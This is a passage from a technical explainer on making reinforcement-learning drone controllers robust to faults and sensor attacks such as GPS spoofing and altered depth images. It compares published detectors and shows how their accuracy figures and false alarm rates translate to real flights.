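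where $\hat f$ is the estimated force of the air, $\phi(x)$ is the network's output and $\hat a$ contains the multipliers. In winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone's average tracking error was 66% smaller than with a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42% and 35% smaller than with two adaptive ones. Adjusting so few numbers also let the researchers prove that the adaptation would remain stable, under stated assumptions.

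Zhou and colleagues built an adaptive policy without a teacher. Their encoder network learned to summarize recent flight by predicting the drone's next movement and reward. This policy flew the 260-gram drone around the reversal in 1.56 seconds, almost as fast as the specialist. The researchers then weakened one rotor on 100 random simulated tracks and recorded how often each policy finished:

| Thrust lost on one rotor | Trained without faults | Randomized, 0–50% loss | Adaptive, 0–50% loss |
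|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | above 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | above 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 0% | 31% | over 70% |

Both kinds of training worked well for losses up to 50%, the largest they included. At greater losses, the randomized policy failed on most tracks and the adaptive policy failed on more than a quarter. In real flights, Zhou and colleagues fitted one undersized propeller, which reduced that rotor's thrust by about 70%, and the adaptive policy still completed both test tracks. Losing a propeller entirely is a separate problem, because the thrust becomes severely lopsided. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that little research on learned controllers has addressed this problem.

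### Training against a simulated adversary

Randomization produces the most harmful conditions only by chance, while an attacker can choose them every time. Adversarial training therefore replaces the average with a worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

The adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s_t$ with a false observation, and the policy $\pi$ chooses its action $a_t$ from that. The drone still moves from its true position. $B(s_t)$ is the allowed set, which contains every false observation the adversary may use. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out the theory of this problem. In their experiments, the adversary could change each number in the observation by at most $\varepsilon$:

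$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ |\hat s_i-s_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

A larger $\varepsilon$ means a stronger adversary, and *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) points out that it requires a more robust policy. However, choosing a very large value to be safe can make the drone useless. Suppose a drone half a metre wide has to pass through a gate 1.5 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side if the drone is centred. If its position estimate can be wrong by up to 30 centimetres, the policy can aim for the middle and get through. If the estimate can be wrong by a metre, no policy that relies on it can guarantee a safe passage, and the best worst-case plan is to stay away from the gate. The analysis in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) similarly implies that a safe policy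 should keep its distance from dangerous states.

Making a policy more robust can also reduce its performance, even when the allowed set is sensible. The three-input policy in the earlier attack example normally turned right at 3 degrees per second, and errors of 5 centimetres could shift that rate by 0.4 degrees per second. Halving all its weights would reduce the shift to 0.2, but it would also reduce the normal turn to 1.5 degrees per second, so the drone would move away from the nearer wall more slowly.

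Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that attacking a policy's observations during training, the obvious way to prepare it for attacks, could severely worsen its performance. In a simulation of a one-legged robot called Hopper, an ordinary policy earned 3,168 points under normal conditions, while a policy that had faced attacks in half of its training steps earned 174. None of their ten simulated test environments involved a drone, so the results don't directly measure performance in flight.

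They had much more success with a penalty for reacting differently to similar observations. In simplified form, training tries to keep this sum small while still earning reward:

$$\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\|^2$$

On Hopper, one version of this method earned a reward of 3,704 in normal conditions and 1,224 under the strongest attack, compared with 734 for the ordinary policy under attack. Hardening the policy therefore didn't have to reduce its normal performance, but the attack still reduced its reward by two-thirds.

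The results of these tests depend heavily on the strength of the simulated attacker. Random noise within the same limit reduced the ordinary Hopper policy's score only to 2,915, so a test with noise alone would have made the policy look quite robust. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains a second network to attack a fixed policy. A perfect attacker would find the lowest reward possible within the allowed set of perturbations, but a trained one may miss the worst perturbation, so its result can overstate the policy's robustness.

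Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that, among policies that use only the current observation, sometimes no single policy is best from every starting state. A policy may have to accept a worse result in one state to do better in another. According to *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), later work showed that a policy with the best average result does exist when the likelihood of each starting state is known. Such a policy is probably good enough for a delivery drone that always leaves from the same few depots.

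Whether a loss in normal performance is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose robust training raises the completion rate under attack from 35% to 80%, and one flight in 10,000 comes under attack. Over a million flights, the training lets 45 more of the 100 attacked flights finish. But if it also makes one normal flight in 10,000 fail, about 100 normal flights fail because of it. The same training would be well worth using near a front line, where almost every flight comes under attack.

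### Results against sensor attacks

*ARMOR* applies teacher-student training to false sensor readings. Its teacher receives the name of the attacked sensor, the size of the error and the duration of the attack, and combines them with the sensor readings into a 20-number summary. The policy acts on this summary alone and never receives the raw readings. The student estimates the summary from the last 200 time steps. Its training minimizes

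$$\|l-\bar l\|^2+\|a(l)-a(\bar l)\|^2+\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$$

where $l$ and $\bar l$ are the student's and teacher's summaries, $a$ is the action the policy takes on each, and the last term penalizes wrong guesses about the type of attack.

The main comparison was with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains the policy together with an opponent. All the tests used one simulator and one model of drone.

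| Training and test | Success: RARL | Success: ARMOR | Crashes: RARL | Crashes: ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of sensor attack, average | 83% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Slowly growing GPS error | 63.2% | 80.7% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope attacks | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Trained on GPS attacks, tested on gyroscope and accelerometer together | 0% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
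| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS attacks | 5% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Trained on gyroscope attacks, tested on GPS and accelerometer together | 5% | 55% | 80% | 8% |

In the standard tests, teacher-student training was only slightly better. Its advantage was much larger when the attack was slow or of a new kind, although 30% to 50% of missions still failed under new attacks. The researchers report no loss of performance in normal flight, but they counted a mission as successful if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. That may be fine for surveying a field, but a delivery drone that lands 5 metres off could end up in the road.

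*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* takes a different approach to unfamiliar attacks when training a drone to reach a destination while keeping apart from other aircraft. Training starts with a policy that has learned to cope with an adversary controlling a tenth of each action, then adds calculated perturbations to the observations and strengthens them in small steps.

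A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow. The difference between this prediction and an updated one a step later is the temporal-difference error. Each stage of training keeps the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous stage, so that stronger attacks do not wipe out what the critic has learned. All the training took 2.35 hours on one computer.

The curriculum-trained policy was then tested with a constant GPS error, which had not been part of its training. It reached its destination in 99% to 100% of flights, while the best of the competing robust policies did so in 20% to 24%. A policy with no robust training did far worse than the curriculum-trained one but better than those competitors, so training for the wrong disturbance can apparently be worse than training for none.

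The size of the gap should be treated with some caution. One competitor, which used the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, failed almost completely, but it may have been undertrained, since the paper lists only 40 training episodes for it in one place and 100 in another. Training included no spoofing, but the team also seems to have chosen which training stage to use partly by comparing results under spoofing, so spoofing would still have influenced the final policy.

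A flight counted as a success in this test if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it had conflicts on the way. In a harder test, false GPS signals made obstacles seem up to 8 metres farther away than they were. Most of the policies still arrived, and the curriculum-trained one needed up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust competitor. Its estimate of its closest approach to an obstacle was inaccurate, but less so than those of the other policies.

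Such training cannot correct an error that the drone has no way to detect. If GPS is the drone's only source of position and is off by 20 metres throughout the flight, the policy cannot detect the error from the flight history, and even a perfectly trained one would deliver the parcel 20 metres from the right place.

### Whether a robust policy still needs a detector

An alarm may seem pointless if a policy can complete its mission under attack. It could even do harm, because a drone that stops whenever the alarm goes off would abandon flights it could have finished.

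This argument is often right for ordinary faults. A delivery company knows how heavy its parcels are and can test the policy with loads heavier than any of them. Nobody needs an alert every time a drone carries a large parcel. If a motor loses 20% of its thrust and the drone flies on safely, a mechanic should find out, but that can usually wait until the drone lands.

Testing gives much weaker assurance against attacks than against faults, because an attacker can choose conditions that the engineers didn't test. The RARL policy trained only on GPS attacks handled them well in the standard tests but failed every mission under a gyroscope attack. An operator who relied on the GPS results would have had no warning of this. Even against kinds of attack that its training had covered, ARMOR failed in about one mission in eight. An on-call supervisor might have rescued some of those missions, but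 only after an alert.

Robustness can also keep an attack hidden for longer. Suppose someone sets up a spoofer beside a delivery route, and each attacked flight has a 12% chance of failing. On average, about seven flights get through before one fails and gives the operator a reason to investigate. If the policy fails on only 1% of attacked flights, the average rises to 99. More parcels arrive, which helps the operator in the short run, but the attacker also gets more chances to practice on the same network and could develop an attack that works on the whole fleet.

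An alarm is most valuable when someone can act on it, for instance by rerouting other drones or finding the transmitter. It is much less valuable on a single drone that crosses a jammed area once and has no contact with its operator. That drone's software might still need the alarm, but only if it has a better option than continuing.

A controller with a detector still needs to be robust, because the detector takes time to recognize an attack. In the earlier example, two seconds of attack turned the drone by 50 degrees. If the detector took that long to respond, a more robust policy that limited the turn to 5 degrees per second would have let the drone turn only 10 degrees, leaving a fallback with a much smaller error to correct.

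Some robust controllers already produce information that a detector could use. When Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues attached an off-center weight to their large drone, several of the student's eight numbers changed sharply. ARMOR's student predicts which type of attack is under way, although this prediction is meant to improve training rather than to alert anyone. Turning such outputs into alarms would take little extra computation, but they may be least accurate under unfamiliar attacks, when an alarm matters most. A heavy parcel can also change them, so a change does not prove that the drone is under attack.

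## How software detects an attack during flight

A false position or an altered depth image reaches the controller as ordinary numbers. Nothing in a single reading marks it as an attack, so a detector has to compare the reading with something else. Most detectors make one of four comparisons, and each comparison tends to miss a different kind of attack.

| What the detector compares | With what | Possible reason for an alarm | Attacks it tends to miss |
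|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor reading | The drone's physics | GPS reports a sideways movement that the motion sensors did not measure | Drift slower than the sensors' own errors |
| An observation | A prediction of it | A wall that was straight ahead has vanished from the depth image | Changes small enough at each step to fit the prediction |
| The input | The training data | The readings form a combination that never occurred in normal flight | False readings that look normal |
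| The controller's reasons | Its usual reasons | Pixels showing empty floor suddenly cause a sharp turn | False information to which the policy responds in its normal way |

A controller's "reasons" here are the parts of its input that shift its output in one direction or another. None of these comparisons can establish intent, because a broken gyroscope can cause the same alarm as an attacker. The difference may not matter much if the drone should stop relying on the reading in either case.

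### Checking a reading against physics

MonoRace's filter makes a crude check of this kind, but slow spoofing can get past it. A common remedy is to add up small disagreements over time, as in the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+r_t-k)$$

Here $r_t$ is the latest disagreement, such as the sideways speed from GPS minus the sideways speed from the IMU. The engineer chooses the disagreement to tolerate, $k$, and a limit, $h$. The alarm goes off when the total $S_t$ passes $h$.

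Suppose the detector checks once a second, with $k$ at 0.25 metres per second and $h$ at 5. If a spoofer drags the reported position sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the total grows by about 0.25 a second. The alarm comes after 20 seconds, when the drone is 10 metres off course. If the spoofer drags the position at only 0.2 metres per second, the total keeps falling back to zero and the alarm never comes, although the drone is 12 metres off course after a minute.

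A smaller $k$ would catch the slower attack, but sensor error limits how small it can be. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high produces a speed error of 0.6 metres per second and a position error of 18 metres after a minute. An attack that drifts more slowly than that can be mistaken for the drone's own error.

Physics checks also need an accurate mathematical model of the aircraft. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* gives this as a reason to learn the normal relationships from flight data instead. Its detector combines several sensors' readings, and Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) reports a peak F1 score of 99.71% for it on a quadrotor whose sensor readings had a false offset. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

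$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A peak score is the best of several, so it overstates what to expect on a new flight. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) reports a range instead. On one of its two drone models, its network scored 0.91 to 0.94 across different conditions, while two neural networks of more ordinary design scored 0.78 to 0.84.

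### Spoofed flights from East Texas A&M

The best recent evidence from real drones comes from a study at East Texas A&M University by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues, described in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026). The team used a public dataset of 96 flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some of the spoofed drones received a single false location, and others received a false location that changed over time.

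The researchers compared eight AI models and tested them on 22 whole flights kept out of the training data. This matters because two stretches of the same flight look much alike, so a model trained on one would do well on the other.

The models used the drone's speed and direction over time to classify short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal. "We don't refer to any GPS-related attributes," said Jinoh Kim, who leads the project. If the speed and direction data really are independent of GPS, a false position cannot show up in them until the autopilot responds to it, so the alarm would come only after the drone had started to go the wrong way.

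Models already trained on large collections of other time series did best. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% from ten consecutive readings, on a measure Harrison describes in the same terms as F1. Harrison does not give a false alarm rate or the recording rate, which determines how long ten readings take. The test used recorded flights, and the team has not yet run the check on a drone in the air.

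Twenty-two test flights contain many stretches of data but only 22 independent examples. Even if a detector classified all 22 correctly, that result would show, with 95% confidence, only that it classifies at least 87% of similar flights correctly.

### Two other checks on satellite positions

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that compares a car's position from satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) with its measured motion. On one dataset, the detector flagged 0.86% of normal samples as attacks and missed 4.32% of attacked ones. On another, it flagged 3.15% and missed 2.72%. A rival network missed only 1.73% on the second dataset but flagged 6.76% of normal samples, so the choice between them depends on whether missed attacks or false alarms do more harm. Cars keep to roads and do not drift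 in the wind, so the same detector might well perform worse on a drone.

Drones that fly in a group can also compare their satellite signals to detect spoofing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes stealthy spoofing as difficult to detect and recommends research into this kind of cooperation. Comparing positions alone may not be enough, because a spoofer can shift every drone's position by the same amount and the formation will still look correct.

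*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes a test based on the spoofer being much closer than the satellites. The spoofer's signals therefore reach the drones with small differences in timing and frequency that genuine signals would not have. In simulation, this evidence weakened with the square of the distance to the transmitter and strengthened with the fourth power of the swarm's size. It was about 123 times as strong for a 300-metre swarm as for a 90-metre one, so the spoofer would have to be about 11 times as far away to escape detection. The test uses 10 or 30 seconds of data, which may be quick enough to catch a slow drift but is far too slow for an attack that steers a drone into a nearby wall.

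### Checking an observation against a prediction

A drone that flies at 1.5 metres per second toward a wall 6 metres away should measure a distance of about 5.25 metres half a second later. If the depth image then shows 7 metres, either the image or the speed estimate is wrong, or the wall has moved. A prediction-based detector applies this check to the whole image. It predicts the next image from recent ones and the drone's last action, then measures how much the real image differs from the prediction.

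Hickling and colleagues cite a 2017 detector by Lin and colleagues that worked this way, with an accuracy of 60% to 100% depending on the attack. The controller can also use the predicted image in place of a suspicious one. However, predicting every pixel is slow, and it is much harder in an open environment than in a simple video game.

A network can instead predict a compressed summary of the data. *Can a drone detect when it's being lied to?* (2026), a project page from Texas A&M University, describes a detector of this type for accelerometer, gyroscope, GPS and barometer readings. It caught 56% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Those figures are poor compared with the 97.5% from East Texas, but this detector was trained only on normal data, with no examples of attacks.

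The prediction can also come from a second source of information. GuardAI, the European project whose definitions of resilience came up earlier, is developing several such checks. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) outlines one that compares the outputs of two networks analyzing the same camera image. One network draws boxes around objects, and the other labels every pixel. If the first detects a car where the second labels the pixels as bare road, an attack may have caused an error in one of them.

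Another part of the project matches the drone's camera view with satellite photographs to refine its estimated position. Comparing that estimate with the GPS position could expose spoofing, because an attacker would have to make both show the same false location. Pikoulis and colleagues present all this as a first version. They still have to combine the parts and test them in the project's use cases, where onboard computing power is limited.

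### Checking the input against the training data

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original. If it is trained only on normal flights, it reconstructs normal readings well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error can serve as an alarm.

For example, an autoencoder might take two inputs, the climb rates measured by GPS and by the barometer. In normal flight they nearly agree, so the network can compress both into their average and use it to reconstruct each one. The detector raises the alarm when the mean squared error between the inputs and their reconstructions exceeds 0.05.

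| GPS climb rate (m/s) | Barometer climb rate (m/s) | Reconstruction | Mean squared error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.05, 2.05 | 0.0025 | No |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.56 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.04 | No |

In the last row, a spoofer could be adding 0.4 metres per second to the GPS climb rate, a false altitude gain of 24 metres a minute, and the detector would accept it. A real autoencoder uses many more inputs and learns less obvious relationships, but it also accepts false data if the resulting error stays below its threshold.

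This method needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch unfamiliar ones. It can also flag harmless readings that were not in the training data, such as those from a drone's first flight in snow. GuardAI is working on a related approach in which a network estimates how uncertain it is about its own output. High uncertainty can be a sign that the input is unlike the network's training data.

### Measuring a controller's reasons with Shapley values

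Hickling and colleagues designed their detector for perturbations that barely change the depth image but greatly change the decision. Such a perturbation has to make the network respond to parts of the image that normally have little influence. The detector looks for this change in influence, which the researchers measured with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players.

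In this example, a controller has two inputs, the depth image and the bearing to the goal. An obstacle and the goal are both slightly to the left. The table gives the turn rate the network outputs when it receives only some of the real inputs, with typical values replacing the rest. Positive numbers mean a right turn.

| Real inputs | Normal turn rate (°/s) | Turn rate with an altered depth image (°/s) |
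|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Depth image only | 20 | −12 |
| Bearing only | −10 | −10 |
| Both | 16 | −20 |

The depth image's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after the bearing. In the normal case, adding it first changes the turn rate from 0 to 20, a contribution of 20. Adding it second changes the turn rate from −10 to 16, a contribution of 26. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 23. The same calculation for the bearing averages −10 and −4, which gives −7. The two Shapley values add up to 16, the actual turn rate.

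With the altered image, the depth image's value is −11 and the bearing's is −9. The bearing's contribution has hardly changed, but the depth image now pushes the drone toward the obstacle.

With more inputs, the average covers every order in which they could be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group that leaves out input $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ have their real values. Forty-eight inputs can be grouped in about 281 trillion ways, so calculating the values exactly is impractical. Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which approximates them by tracing the output back through the network's layers.

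### From a depth image to an alarm

The most successful version of the detector works in six steps:

1. Software converts measurements from a simulated laser scanner into depth images. The policy receives five at a time, or 163,840 pixel values in total.
2. The first half of the policy condenses them into 48 numbers.
3. The second half combines those numbers with the distance and bearing to the goal, and puts out a forward speed and a turn rate.
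4. DeepSHAP estimates how much each of the 48 numbers contributed to the turn rate. The researchers ignored the forward speed because it stayed at its maximum.
5. The detector collects these contributions over ten steps and passes them to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. This is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps.
6. The LSTM network puts out a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as an attack, and the drone stops.

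The 48 numbers have no obvious meaning to a person, so an engineer could not read this as an explanation. But the LSTM network only has to learn how the contributions usually change from one step to the next.

### What the attack did to the drone

The quadcopter flew in the AirSim simulator at up to 1.5 metres per second toward one of two goals 20 metres ahead. The attacker had the policy's weights and altered the depth image over 20 iterations, each changing a pixel's value by 1/255 of its range. Hickling and colleagues describe the distortion as almost imperceptible.

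In these images, though, a pixel's full range represents 100 metres, so 1/255 of it is 39 centimetres. The published formula sets no limit on the total change, so taken literally, it would let 20 iterations change a distance by 7.8 metres. Whether a person can see the difference matters little when nobody is looking at the image, but a physics check might detect an error that large.

An altered image counted as a successful attack if it changed the turn rate by at least 30 degrees per second, a third of the full range. The success rate levelled off at about 61% even with stronger settings (one passage in the paper gives 68%). Heavier distortion made the attack less effective, apparently because the policy responded almost randomly to a ruined image and sometimes came close to its original decision.

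The attack was strongest when the drone had to turn to avoid an obstacle. With the goal straight ahead, the attack changed the drone's turn rate by about 25 degrees per second when the obstacle was 3 metres away and by 62 when it was 1.5 metres away. At 1 metre, the attack had no effect. The obstacle filled the whole image at that distance, which may have left no edges for the attack to exploit.

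Because the drone usually recovered from one altered image, the researchers attacked five steps in a row at a random point in the flight. The drone then completed the course 35% of the time.

The paper compares that figure with a 97% completion rate without an attack, but the drone in those runs also had an obstacle-avoidance aid called an artificial potential field. The aid turns the drone away from any obstacle within 3 metres, which requires the obstacles' positions. The researchers switched it off in the attacked runs to represent a drone that could no longer identify obstacles.

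A fairer baseline is the 80% of runs that the unattacked drone completed without the aid. Against that baseline, the attack lowered success by 45 percentage points rather than 62. The paper's conclusion reports a 56% reduction, which matches the relative fall from 80% to 35%. This comparison may still be inexact, since the 80% seems to come from a network that also trained without the aid.

A drop of 45 points is still very large, and it supports the premise that attacks can destroy reliability, at least in simulation. But the experiment does not show how the drone would have performed under attack with the aid switched on. If the aid got its obstacle positions from a sensor the attacker could not reach, it might have prevented many of the crashes.

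### How often the detector was right

Hickling and colleagues tried three kinds of network as the detector.

| Detector network | Contributions it used | Accuracy | Time to calculate contributions | Time to judge them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, fully connected | Individual pixels | 56% | 13.14 s | 0.056 s |
| Convolutional, designed for images | Individual pixels | 80% | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
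| Recurrent (LSTM) | The 48 internal numbers | 90–91% | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The simple network did little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The convolutional network did much better but was too slow to use in flight. Its calculation took 13.33 seconds (about 21 seconds elsewhere in the paper), long enough for the drone to cover the entire 20 metres to its goal. Working with 48 numbers instead of every pixel made the explanation about 700 times faster. Choosing the drone's action, explaining that choice and checking for an attack together took 0.076 seconds.

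The convolutional detector was tested on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked states, and the recurrent detector was also trained on equal numbers of each. On a balanced test like this, an accuracy of 90% means the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate add up to 20%. The paper does not report the two rates separately, so the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of normal states, which makes a large difference to the number of false alarms over a whole flight.

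The detector missed at most 20% of attacked states, so it must also have flagged many attacks that had little effect. At least 39% of altered images changed the turn rate by less than 30 degrees per second, and about half of those, or more, must still have caused an alarm. Such alarms are useful to an operator who wants to know about an attacker nearby, but less useful to a drone that stops for each alarm, since it would stop unnecessarily.

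There is no figure for detection delay, and it cannbe worked out from the computing time. The detector uses a window of ten steps, but the attack in the flight tests lasted only five, so it never filled the window. The length of a step in the simulation is also unclear. Training episodes averaged only 16 steps, although reaching a goal took at least 13 seconds, so a step was probably much longer than 0.076 seconds. If a step lasted half a second, waiting for five altered steps would take 2.5 seconds, enough time for the drone to fly almost 4 metres.

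It is also hard to tell how much the Shapley values helped. The researchers expected that a network given the depth images directly would miss such small changes, but they report no test of this. They also don't report how well the LSTM network would detect attacks from the 48 numbers alone. If it did equally well, the drone would not need to compute the Shapley values.

The conditions favored the detector in other ways too. It was apparently trained and tested on the same attack, at the same settings and in the same simulator. The results are therefore little evidence of how well it would handle a different kind of perturbation or a noisy real sensor. The attacker also did not try to avoid detection.

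### Monitoring the reward a controller expects

A detector that examines a policy's reasons for its actions is poorly suited to detecting GPS spoofing. If a spoofed signal makes the receiver report that the drone is 20 metres too far east, a healthy policy steers it west for normal reasons, which gives the detector nothing unusual to flag.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, detect such attacks by monitoring a different internal signal, the critic network's predictions of future reward. A critic normally runs only during training, but here it also runs during flight. Its predictions follow a fairly steady pattern as an undisturbed drone approaches its goal. In the simulation, spoofing lowered these predictions.

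The detector estimates how long ago the pattern last changed by keeping a probability for each possible length of time. At every step, each length either grows by one step or, with a small fixed probability, resets to zero. The detector then gives more weight to the lengths that best fit the critic's latest prediction, and it raises an alarm if the most probable length falls below a limit. This method requires no examples of attacks, and it can update its estimate at every step instead of waiting to fill a window.

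In the test, the attack gradually moved the drone's estimated position toward a false location over 50 steps. Panda and Guo report fewer false alarms and missed attacks than with conventional spoofing detectors and several other methods.

The alarm rule as published would also go off at the start of every flight, when the time since the last change is always short, so a real system would have to ignore the first few steps. An obstacle that suddenly appears might look like an attack because it also lowers the expected reward. A careful spoofer could try to choose a false route that changes the expected reward much as a normal flight would.

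### Scores that cannot be compared

The percentages for these detectors range from 56% to 99.71%, but they should not be used to rank the detectors because the studies count success in different ways.

Hickling and colleagues point out two differences in how earlier studies measured detection. Tekgul and colleagues (2022) judged whole episodes, so their detector had many chances to catch each attack. A detector that catches 60% of attacked moments would catch 99.99% of attacks if it had ten independent chances at each, although its false alarms would add up in the same way. Lin and colleagues removed unsuccessful attacks from the data before reporting a detection rate above 99%. If 61 of 100 attacks succeed and a detector catches only those, it scores 100% by that method and 61% if every attack counts.

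Hickling and colleagues list their 91% beside a 70% detection rate from a study of navigation on a flat map. The two studies used different tasks and controllers, so the gap is almost no evidence of which detector is better.

The results from cars illustrate a less obvious problem with F1 scores. The last row of this table follows from the paper's other figures.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|
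| F1 | 95.35% | 97.77% |
| False alarm rate, per normal sample | 0.86% | 3.15% |
| Missed attacks | 4.32% | 2.72% |
| Share of samples under attack | about 15% | about 65% |

The detector has the higher F1 score on Dataset 3, even though it flags normal samples almost four times as often there. This is because so many samples are under attack that there are fewer normal ones to flag by mistake. If only 15% of the samples in Dataset 3 had been under attack, the same error rates would have produced an F1 score of about 90%. On a delivery route where attacks are rare, the score would be far lower. The 97.5% from East Texas has the same limitation, because more than half of the flights in that dataset were spoofed.

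A fair comparison would run the detectors on the same flights and report each one's false alarm rate, share of attacks missed and detection delay. The car study's table of rival networks makes this kind of comparison for the first two measures, and is more informative than any ranking across papers.

### Attacking the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it together with the controller. In place of the most harmful change to the input, the attacker looks for the most harmful one that causes no alarm:

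$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\delta}\ \text{harm}(x+\eta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x+\eta)\le 0.5$$

where $D$ is the detector's output. Since a learned detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can calculate its gradient just as for the policy. Hickling and colleagues left attacks on their detector for later work.

In *Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Asif, Rahman and colleagues attacked an autoencoder that checks GPS data. They used the same gradient sign methods used against policies and assumed the attacker knows the detector's model. To defend the detector, they generated artificial data around its weak points and added both this data and the attacked samples to its training set. They report that the detector became much more robust and had a low false alarm rate. But this defense is a form of adversarial training, so an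 unfamiliar attack may still evade it.

Even a detector that an attacker can evade may limit the damage. In the CUSUM example, a spoofer must keep the drift below about 0.25 metres per second to avoid an alarm. That rules out a sudden diversion and gives other checks more time to work. A learned detector may also restrict the attacker, but there is no simple number for how much.

An attacker may also want to trigger a false alarm. Asif and colleagues note that small changes to a GPS signal can make a detector label harmless data as an attack. If the drone stops whenever that happens, an attacker could keep it out of an area without misleading its controller.

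## How accurate a detector must be when nobody checks its alarms

Hickling and colleagues want a detector to work "with high certainty and in real time", but they don't quantify either requirement. How accurate it must be depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks the camera image first, a false alarm takes a minute of their time, but if the drone acts on its own, every false alarm can cause an unnecessary stop or landing.

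### What 91% accuracy means over a whole flight

Their best detector was right about 91% of the time on equal numbers of normal and attacked moments. Assume that it flags 9% of normal moments and makes one judgment per computing cycle, every 0.076 seconds. In a ten-minute flight with no attack, the number of false alarms is then

$$\frac{600}{0.076}\times 0.09\approx 710$$

or more than one a second. The published design stops the drone at the first alarm, which would come less than a second into the flight on average.

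Both assumptions could be wrong. A detector with 91% accuracy could flag anywhere from 0% to 18% of normal moments. And if it made a judgment only every half second, it would raise 108 false alarms instead of 710. Whether the errors are independent affects how they are grouped but not their total. If flagged moments came in runs of 50, the 710 false alarms would amount to about 14 separate interruptions.

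Suppose an operator requires fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 such flights. The detector makes about 7.9 million judgments over those flights, so it can wrongly flag at most about one normal moment in 8 million, a rate roughly 700,000 times lower than 9%.

Crewed aviation is stricter still. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, 2021) uses a tentative limit of one unplanned loss of service per 100,000 flight hours for airliner receivers that check their own satellite positions. The drone operator's limit works out to one false alarm per 167 hours, about 600 times more lenient.

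Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. Suppose it misses 9% of attacked moments and flags 9% of normal ones, and its scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold were high enough to flag only one normal moment in 8 million, the detector would catch about 0.7% of attacked moments. A single moment rarely contains enough evidence to give an unsupervised drone the certainty it needs.

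### False alarms as a denial of service

If false alarms keep stopping a drone, it is about as useless as if an attacker kept stopping it. Joerger and colleagues point out that without a limit on false alerts, designers could make a monitor appear safer by having it raise the alarm more often, but that the interruptions would make the system "impractical or even unsafe". An unplanned landing is also risky, especially when the drone is over a road.

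Drone software already has to make this compromise. The free autopilot software ArduPilot checks for bad position estimates and, by default, lands a drone that is flying itself when the check fails. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* page, raising the check's limit lets a drone with a bad compass or GPS reading fly further away before it lands, while lowering it means an aggressive maneuver can force a healthy drone down. Setting the limit to zero turns the check off, and operators may well be tempted to do that after a few needless landings.

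One user of PX4, another free autopilot, described such a problem in a forum post, *Failsafe Triggered*. Multicopters kept going into a "blind land" a little over four minutes into the flight, and GPS signal quality was not the cause. Letting the software wait up to 10 seconds before reacting made the landings less frequent, but the drones then began to circle when they should have hovered. This is only one user's account, but it shows that a false alarm can recur at the same point in every flight.

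Drones in a fleet usually run the same detector. If low sun triggers a false alarm on one drone, it may do the same on every drone flying in that light, and the operator could then lose the whole service for the evening.

### How often an alarm is right

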